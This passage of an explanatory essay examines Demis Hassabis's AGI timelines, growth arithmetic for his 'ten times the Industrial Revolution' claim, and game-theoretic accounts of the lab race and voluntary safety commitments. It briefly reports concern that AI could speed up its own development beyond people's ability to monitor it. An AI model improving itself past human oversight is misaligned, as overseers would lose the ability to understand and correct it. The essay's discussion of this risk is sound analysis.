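| Metaculus, an open forecasting platform | End of 2024 | A system that passes a long Turing test and other exams, and can guide a robot to build a model car | Even odds by about 2031 |
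| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| The same survey | Late 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |

The last two rows show how much wording can matter. The median answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, since a job is made up of tasks. Perhaps people asked about tasks picture a computer getting better at each one, while people asked about occupations picture nurses, judges and plumbers. Both questions were about what would be possible, not when employers would make the change.

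The Metaculus question requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Someone who agreed with Hassabis about when AI will match the brain's cognitive abilities could still give Metaculus a later date if they thought robot hands would take longer. Without the car requirement, the question would be closer to his definition, although a system could pass the remaining tests without making any original discovery.

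The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly collects predictions from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The panel's "rapid" scenario is close to what Hassabis expects, but the experts gave it less than a 25% chance by 2030, against 28% for a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and the researchers in the survey answered even earlier, so both sets of answers are better evidence of what people thought then than of what they would say now.

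The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has the most detailed recent forecast, which gives dates for two events. The second event is the better comparison with Hassabis's forecast because it covers virtually all tasks, not just AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Three months before that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given the first event only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

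The group estimates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR attributed 80% of an overall speed-up of 2 to AI, and one way to reach the group's figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the overall speed-up is right, the same formula gives only 1.3. Before the report, even the group's fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. One heavily redacted report can move the group's forecast by a year or more, so the forecast will probably change again.

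Several other methods led the group to similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. The methods are less independent than they look, because most use recent data about the same company and assume that its progress will continue. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although the group itself wants a pause.

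The heads of the labs use definitions that suit what they are building. Amodei's Nobel-level system would be about as capable as Hassabis's AGI in many fields but would not need to match people in every field. Sam Altman has dismissed the term AGI but told a summit in India in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. OpenAI's March 2028 goal is more modest and easier to check because it specifies a job and a month. In November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, as 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports. He called for companies to agree on limits because he feared that people's ability to understand and monitor the models would not keep up.

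### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the LEAP panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd did better on that question, with a forecast of six hours.

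Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium problems was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

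Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar mistake that became apparent sooner. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. She was reacting to a very uncertain estimate, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the later figure of a working week showed that her forecast had indeed been too low.

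Forecasts of rapid technical progress have held up better than forecasts of large economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. The *AI 2027* scenario was somewhat too fast overall. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%.

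AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of famous predictions, lists only one of five settled forecasts as having come true by August 2026, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei was wrong about how soon AI would write 90% of code, Altman about agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Musk about AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew can't give a reliable success rate, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict advances too early, even when panels of forecasters predict them too late.

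Todd suggests assuming that what the leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months, which means multiplying their waiting times by between one and three. That would turn the four years Hassabis allowed at Stanford into a date between 2030 and 2038, and his October estimate of two to three years into a date between late 2028 and late 2035. Todd drew the rule from short forecasts made during unusually fast progress, and Hassabis has been more cautious than most of his rivals, so the later dates may be too pessimistic.

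## Ten times the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster

Someone who accepts Hassabis's date can still disagree with him about what AGI would do. At Stanford he said it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. According to the transcript, he multiplied the two to get "a hundred X" and said even that was probably an underestimate. In his July essay, he qualified the comparison with "perhaps". As a forecast of income, the claim goes well beyond what most economists expect, including many who take AGI seriously. A weaker version, one Industrial Revolution in a decade, is at least conceivable.

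### What he means by a new era

Hassabis calls the era around AGI's arrival the singularity. In the July essay, he likened AGI to electricity or fire and wrote that even the internet and mobile phones are too small to compare. Fire and electricity changed human life over very different periods, so the comparison shows that he expects a great change but not how great.

The older meanings of "singularity" are more specific. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

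In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people's existing models of the world would stop working once there were minds greater than their own. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected their arrival to end the human era, whereas Hassabis expects a new human era to begin.

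Under Hassabis's definition, a new era could begin with AGI even if AI then improved at a steady pace and economists could forecast the effects. If Vinge was right, nobody could put a number like "ten times" on what comes next. Hassabis takes Good's mechanism seriously, since his essay warns about systems that improve themselves, but he does not make it part of the definition. His colleagues use the old terms loosely too. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) applies "intelligence explosion" to societies of agents that can do more together than any single model.

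### The arithmetic

"Impact" has no unit, but income per person is a reasonable first measure. If the Industrial Revolution raised it by 1% a year for a century, income would have multiplied by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. The table shows what Hassabis's comparison would require over ten years. These calculations are illustrations, and he has not endorsed them.

| Reading of the claim | Income after ten years | Growth needed each year |
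|---|---|---|
| The same change, ten times faster | 2.7 times as high | 10.5% |
| Ten times that multiple, in a decade | 27 times as high | 39% |
| Ten times the logarithmic gain, in a decade | About 21,000 times as high | 170% |

The last row shows what ten Industrial Revolutions in a decade would literally mean. Growth compounds, so income would multiply by 2.7 every year for ten years. If growth compounds continuously, this is the only row in which the growth rate is a hundred times as high. The hundredfold figure compares speeds, since ten times as much change would happen in a tenth of the time.

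The assumption of 1% a year is about right for the nineteenth century but too high for the early Industrial Revolution. Angus Maddison estimated that British income per head grew from about $1,700 in 1820 to $4,900 in 1913, in 1990 prices, or 1.1% a year. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found growth of less than 0.5% a year from 1760 to 1830. Assuming 0.5% a year for a century instead would lower the three growth rates in the table to about 5%, 32% and 65%.

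Only the first row has any precedent. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades, and Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, mentions many other cases of double-digit growth. But those countries could catch up by copying technology richer countries had already developed. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for a decade.

One could also compare how much growth sped up. AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu says in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that world output once took centuries to double and has lately taken 20 to 25 years. Another acceleration of that size would mean output doubling every five years or less, which is growth of at least 15% a year. That rate is faster than the one in the first row and much slower than the one in the second.

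Hassabis could reply that income is the wrong measure. GDP counts what people pay for, so it barely includes the protein structures that DeepMind gave away, and a cure for a disease can be worth far more to patients than its price. That is a fair criticism of GDP, but if "impact" means something broader, nobody can say whether AGI has had ten times as much of it as the Industrial Revolution.

### Why growth could be very fast

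The main economic argument for very fast growth is that AI could act as labour that people can copy. A company can add AI workers by buying more computers, whereas it has to find and train human workers, and the workforce of a rich country grows slowly.

If the computers for one AI worker cost $100,000 and earn $50,000 a year after running costs, an owner who reinvests half the earnings can increase the stock of AI workers by 25% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu formalize this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI*. They find that the effective workforce could grow at double-digit rates even at today's computing prices if running an AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs. They say the amount of computation needed is very uncertain. Earnings per AI worker might also fall as their number grew, which would slow the expansion.

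A second argument concerns research. A standard growth model puts it this way:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With human researchers, R grows slowly. If AI does the research, better technology produces more and better researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and the formula gives infinite technology at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. When β is larger, growth slows down.

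The evidence on β is discouraging. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. For research to speed itself up across the whole economy, the number of AI researchers would have to grow much faster than technology improves, which is possible if they are cheap to copy.

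History offers some support. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years. One explanation is that for most of that time, more food led to more people, who had more ideas and produced more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, since greater wealth would again produce more minds. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

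Some people in the AI industry expect growth in this range. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists estimates of 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei and 30% or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It also includes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who suggests planning for the economy to double in the 2030s, which the brief treats as growth of 100% a year. A 27-fold rise in ten years would need faster growth than Aschenbrenner's 30%.

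### What could hold it back

Even very capable AI would speed up only some kinds of work, and the rest could limit the whole economy. The economist William Baumol described this problem in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy, because nobody can live in a think-piece. If people need the two products in fixed proportions:

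growth in output = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. With s at one half and k at 100, output rises to 1.98 times its original level.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what AGI could do without good robots. Figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) imply that cognitive work is about 60% of all tasks in the American economy. If AI did all of that work instantly and everyone moved to the remaining 40%, output would rise to 2.5 times its current level. It would rise to about 6 times if, as Korinek and colleagues assume, people can partly replace one kind of task with another. So fully automating cognitive work might produce one Industrial Revolution, or perhaps two. For a 27-fold rise, AI would have to take over at least 81% of all work with that assumption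 and 96% without it, including much of building, farming and nursing.

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic. They use a model of the American economy to work out the consequences of different assumptions about AI, and they don't assign probabilities to the results.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks affected | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP growth | Labour's share of income | Unemployment |
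|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% | 59.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% | 56.1% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 15.4% | 45.2% | 11.9% |

If growth stayed at the extreme scenario's rate for ten years, the economy would become about 4.7 times as large. That is more than the growth multiple for the Industrial Revolution in the first row of the earlier table, but far less than ten times that multiple. Growth could be faster than in this scenario, which assumes that AI does only about half of cognitive work. A system that met Hassabis's definition could in principle do all of it. The model also leaves out advances in robotics.

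The most surprising result is that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because scientists still have to run physical experiments and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. But Hassabis made a similar point about experiments at Davos, when he explained why chemistry would be harder to automate than code.

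Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think adoption will be the main obstacle. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the slow process by which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around electric motors. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the change will take decades and that people will have time to respond. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as one.

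The adoption figures so far favour Narayanan and Kapoor, although one could reply that AI needs no new factory building and that an AGI could help redesign the company that uses it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the work in the American economy, but that people were using it for only about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. Ramp's economist said that only coding agents had meaningfully raised productivity for most office workers who might use such products.

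Growth also has physical limits. If world output kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would be about 30 times as large in a century. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, says there are not enough of the resources people now use to support that. A 27-fold rise would mean nearly the same expansion in ten years. Growth could rely more on software and medicine than on steel, and new technology could provide substitutes for scarce materials. But power stations and mines take years to build, so a decade would leave little time to try again if a first attempt failed.

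Promising technology has also disappointed before. Harford (2025) recalls in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that American growth slumped after 1970. At the end of the 1960s, an economist could have predicted that growth would double, given cheap travel, a huge rise in education and computers that helped design better computers.

### The American economy in late 2026

The economy does not yet look transformed. Korinek and colleagues note that AI had only muted effects on the labour market in the American data available by September 2026, even though people were using it much more. Even in their substantial scenario, the economy grows by 5.4%, faster than the 4.7% growth of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

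Over the past century, American income per person has grown about 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. Fitting an Industrial Revolution into a decade would require about five times that growth rate.

Another figure to watch is labour's share of income, which Korinek and colleagues put at 60% today. In their "substantial" scenario it falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A small drop would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because the share was already falling before chatbots existed.

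The muted effects so far are consistent with either a modest future or the start of an extreme one. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. An economist watching GDP would see little reason for alarm until shortly before 2029, the year Hassabis now treats as the late case for AGI.

### His quarrel with economists

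Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he was "a little bit astounded" by how sceptical economists were. When they asked where AI was in the GDP figures, he wanted to tell them that it was ten times the Industrial Revolution and that they should start planning. He was right that planning has to begin before the effects show up, but his answer repeated the forecast without giving the evidence the economists were asking for.

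Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the 4.6% of tasks he thought companies could profitably automate by an average cost saving of 14.4%. The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs came from studies of much weaker models, so the estimate, though reasonable in 2024, is now largely out of date. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) still described a debate between Acemoglu's view and forecasts of more than 30% growth a year. Their own model, GATE, produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

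In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter about preparing for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Nolan reports that they wanted more research into AI's effects and some guardrails before those effects arrived. The signatories agree with Hassabis on the need to prepare, and to some extent on the size of the change, but signing does not commit them to his tenfold figure. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, collected sixteen studies of how AI at or above human level could affect work, companies and inequality.

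The economists who still object have given specific reasons. Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth over the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years means growing by 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll lists five things that would all have to happen, according to Nolan:

- Automation spreads much faster than it ever has before.
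- People keep spending money on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand to absorb all the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident damages trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

Moll suspects that people in AI companies are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy. He compares them to German industry insiders who made the same kind of mistake during the 2022 gas crisis. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those insiders underestimated how well an economy could adapt to losing one input, whereas AI might eventually replace the workers who do the adapting.

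Imas is also Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, so one of the clearest objections to Hassabis's number comes from inside the company he chairs. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers an explanation for the missing growth, distinguishing a single agent's competence, such as its skill at coding, from the ability of many agents to work together. Companies produce things by coordinating many people, so a brilliant agent that cannot fit into an organisation changes little. When Imas announced the essay in November, he called the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential progress in agents' abilities.

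If agents learned to coordinate well, companies might grow much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a company stops expanding when organising one more task inside it costs more than buying it from outside. Agents that lowered the cost of organising work inside a company would raise that limit. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure, so economists could track wages as well as GDP. Most AI benchmarks do not yet measure coordination.

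The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched on 16 September 2026 to publish and debate ideas about a world with AGI. According to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), Shane Legg is the institute's managing editor and runs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In their launch essay, they use Hassabis's strict definition of AGI and expect the remaining gaps to close "soon", according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

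The DeepMind Institute is a partial answer to Hassabis's call at Stanford for economists and philosophers to join the discussion. It started with his July essay and pieces on economic policy, AI reasoning and utopian thought, and by the end of October it had added others on science, the value of work and access for poorer countries. Google is an awkward host for this debate because it sells AI. But the institute says its essays should not be read as Google's official view, and it has published work by Imas and his co-authors, who are more cautious about the economy than Hassabis, one of its directors.

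### Post-scarcity

Hassabis thinks AGI could lead to a post-scarcity world, in which resources no longer limit what people can do. At Stanford he spoke of travelling to the stars and using the resources of the whole solar system, and said this could happen in the next 10, 20 or 30 years. He argued that every economic system so far had assumed scarcity and a zero-sum world, where one person's gain is another's loss. A world without those limits would therefore probably need a system that people haven't tried yet.

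The argument is flawed because scarcity does not imply zero-sum competition. When a farmer trades wheat for a blacksmith's plough, both can gain even though wheat and iron are scarce. The Industrial Revolution made most people in rich countries better off while almost everything was still scarce. Hassabis may mean that nations would have less reason to fight over oil or land, which is plausible, but AGI would not create the first non-zero-sum world.

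Levin compared this kind of long-range thinking to an essay by John Maynard Keynes, and Hassabis agreed that the world needed another Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes looked past the Depression to 2030, around when Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would then have solved the "economic problem" of meeting their basic needs, and might work 15 hours a week.

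Keynes was roughly right about income but wrong about work. People in rich countries used much of the extra money to buy more things instead of working less. He had partly foreseen the difficulty, since he distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be ahead of others, which might never be satisfied.

The economist Fred Hirsch later called the objects of that second desire positional goods. AGI could make houses very cheap to build, but it could not give everyone a house on the same beach. Only one person can win an election or come first in a race, and audiences have limited time to watch films, however many AI can produce. Land, status and attention would stay scarce, and people would probably spend more of their money competing for them as other things became cheaper. Electricity and computing would also cost money as long as AI workers needed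 them.

The distribution of income gives Hassabis a better argument for changing the economic system. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects human labour to play a smaller role as AI advances, which matters because most people live on what they earn from work. In the extreme scenario of the 2026 paper, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged because workers' share of the economy is a quarter smaller. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages are 11.5% lower for desk jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other occupations. Millions of people could therefore be unable to afford a comfortable life even if society were rich enough to provide one for everyone.

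Hassabis's colleagues propose remedies less radical than a new economic system. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies for managing the disruption. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 and recommends building the response around a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50%, for example, someone with no earnings would receive $12,000, someone who earned $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $24,000. The idea is decades old and would work within a market economy, but if wages collapsed, governments would have to raise most of the money by taxing capital.

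## Why he says competing labs cannot slow down alone

Economic policy can only help if the AI systems are safe, and Hassabis doubts that competing companies can take enough care. At Stanford, Levin reminded him that he had long wanted the frontier labs to regulate themselves, for example by holding back technologies that threatened safety. Levin said the labs were now competing at breakneck speed, and asked whether Hassabis still believed in self-regulation or wanted the government to step in.

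Hassabis wanted some form of urgent government involvement. In the transcript McDowell introduced, he described a "double race". The companies are racing one another, which he called "pretty life or death for them", and so are the United States and China. A lab that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that simply releases it. Hassabis called this a prisoner's dilemma and said it leads to a race to the bottom. He still hoped for some cooperation, because the heads of the labs already discuss safety with each other and none of them wants a catastrophe.

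### Companies and countries

Hassabis had said at Davos in January that a slightly slower pace might be better for society, but that it would require coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down together would be hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, only the competition between companies would remain, and he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work that out.

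The history of the race gives some reason to doubt that China is the main obstacle. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, argues that Elon Musk and Sam Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China. After failing to buy DeepMind in 2014, Musk helped found OpenAI the following year. The reviewer suspects that citing China is a rationalisation, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to nuclear treaties. But Chinese labs have since become serious competitors, so competition with them could keep the race going even if it didn't start it.

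Mallaby spent eight days meeting AI researchers and companies in China in March 2026. At a book launch recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that, to his surprise, they cared about AI safety. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agreement may be less hopeless than Amodei thinks. Hassabis himself was gloomy about international rules in February 2025, just after the United States and Britain refused to sign a summit statement on AI safety. He told Axios (2025) that such rules work only if most nations agree to them.

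### The prisoner's dilemma

The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both do better if neither talks than if both do. Suppose two AI labs each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The numbers below are illustrative units of benefit, with Lab A's first in each pair.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
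| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Rushing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and Lab B faces the same choice. So both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Promising to be careful doesn't change this, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise.

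Now suppose that an outside enforcer charges any lab that rushes a penalty of 2.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A rushes | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A now earns 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A earns 0 by being careful and −1 by rushing. Both labs therefore choose to be careful. This is the formal argument for an enforcer such as the Standards Body that Hassabis proposed in July.

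In this example, rushing gains a lab 1 unit, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter it if the enforcer always catches the offender. If the enforcer catches only half of offenders, the penalty has to be above 2. The penalty also has to grow with the prize, which is enormous by Hassabis's estimate of AGI's impact. If the first lab to build AGI would get 10 units instead of 4, rushing past a careful rival would gain it 7, and a penalty of 2 would not deter it.

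Labs also compete repeatedly, which can make being careful worthwhile without an enforcer. Suppose each lab is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. Suppose also that the lab that rushes first gains 1 unit immediately but loses 2 in each later round. With these numbers, being careful is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But each lab must be able to tell when the other has rushed, and must expect the competition to continue. A lab that thinks its next model could settle the race has little reason to worry about later rounds, and on Hassabis's timeline labs could be in that position within a few years.

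### The stag hunt

The first table leaves out the harm a disaster could also do to the lab that rushed. Suppose the risk of disaster lowers each lab's payoff by 2 units on average, whether one lab rushes or both do.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Lab A rushes | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A now does better by being careful too, getting 3 instead of 2. If Lab B rushes, Lab A still does better by rushing, because the danger exists anyway and rushing at least lets it keep up. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each is tempted to chase a hare instead if he thinks the others will leave.

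A stag hunt doesn't need a penalty, but each lab has to trust the other to be careful. In this example, Lab A should be careful if it thinks Lab B is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Verification, such as letting outside inspectors see each lab's safety tests, could provide that confidence. Cooperation gets harder with more labs. If there were six, and one rushing lab were enough to spoil the outcome, each lab would need to be about 87% confident in each of the other five, assuming they decide independently.

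Hassabis's answer to Levin has elements of both games. He said a lab gains by defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but also that nobody wants a catastrophe, which suggests a stag hunt. He added that the heads of the labs need more forums for candid discussion. Talking would help a lot in a stag hunt, where each lab wants to be careful if the others are, but would do little in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

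A lab that is confident its rivals are being careful will take advantage of them in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but will be careful too in a stag hunt. If labs delayed models after inspectors had confirmed that their rivals were doing the same, that would be good evidence for a stag hunt. Accepting inspection on equal terms would be weaker evidence, since a lab might agree to it just to look responsible.

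The release of ChatGPT in 2022 looks a little like a stag hunt that failed. According to *Book review*, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing models until OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. A false rumour can end cooperation in a stag hunt, but it would make no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each company is already better off rushing. However, the companies may have been cautious only because they didn't know how popular a chatbot would be.

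### How voluntary restraint has fared

Anthropic made the best-known promise to slow down in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, about a month after Amodei said at Davos that the companies could work things out.

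Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This outcome is the zero in the first table. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

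Some promises in Anthropic's new policy suit a stag hunt. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have catastrophic risk under control and it has not yet matched their protections. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that its model is safe. But it admits that it often won't know whether these conditions hold, so the promises may mean little without better verification.

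Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. These safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but Anthropic expects it may be impossible for one company to provide the protections that more capable models need.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. But they also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers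 believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Google has a mixed record on safety promises. At an international summit in 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter of protest, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Publishing a document on time is far easier than delaying a model, so the episode is a poor sign for harder promises.

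Google showed more restraint on 30 September 2026, when it said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has a section on independent external testing. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra four weeks before the announcement, so Google held back while a rival was already ahead. This is evidence against the idea that labs always rush, although limiting a release sets a lab back much less than stopping work on the model.

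### The CERN alternative

Hassabis told Levin that he had never wanted a race. He would have preferred a shared, CERN-like facility where the best researchers criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have come ten years later, but the public would have benefited before then, because researchers could have used parts of the work to build specialised systems such as AlphaFold. A system that only predicts protein structures can help find drugs without the risks of a general agent.

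According to *Book review*, Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby says that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, then used what they had learned to set up a rival, OpenAI.

One objection is that no government would have paid for it. Hassabis struggled to find investors in 2010, and Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis gave up half of DeepMind for $2 million from Peter Thiel. A government would probably not have been more willing to take the risk. But the idea became more plausible once DeepMind had results. By Mallaby's account, Google eventually spent nearly a billion dollars a year on the laboratory, and European governments already spend more than that on CERN. Costs have risen enormously since then. Mallaby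 cited leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI needs to raise $660 billion by 2030, though some of that is for competing with other companies and serving its users.

A single facility would also concentrate power. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they argued that Google should not control AI, and the same worry would apply to any group of governments with a monopoly on AGI. CERN answers to its member states, publishes its results and does no military work, but it can be open because its discoveries have little military use. If an AGI facility published its methods, anyone with enough computers could copy them, and if it kept them secret, it would concentrate power.

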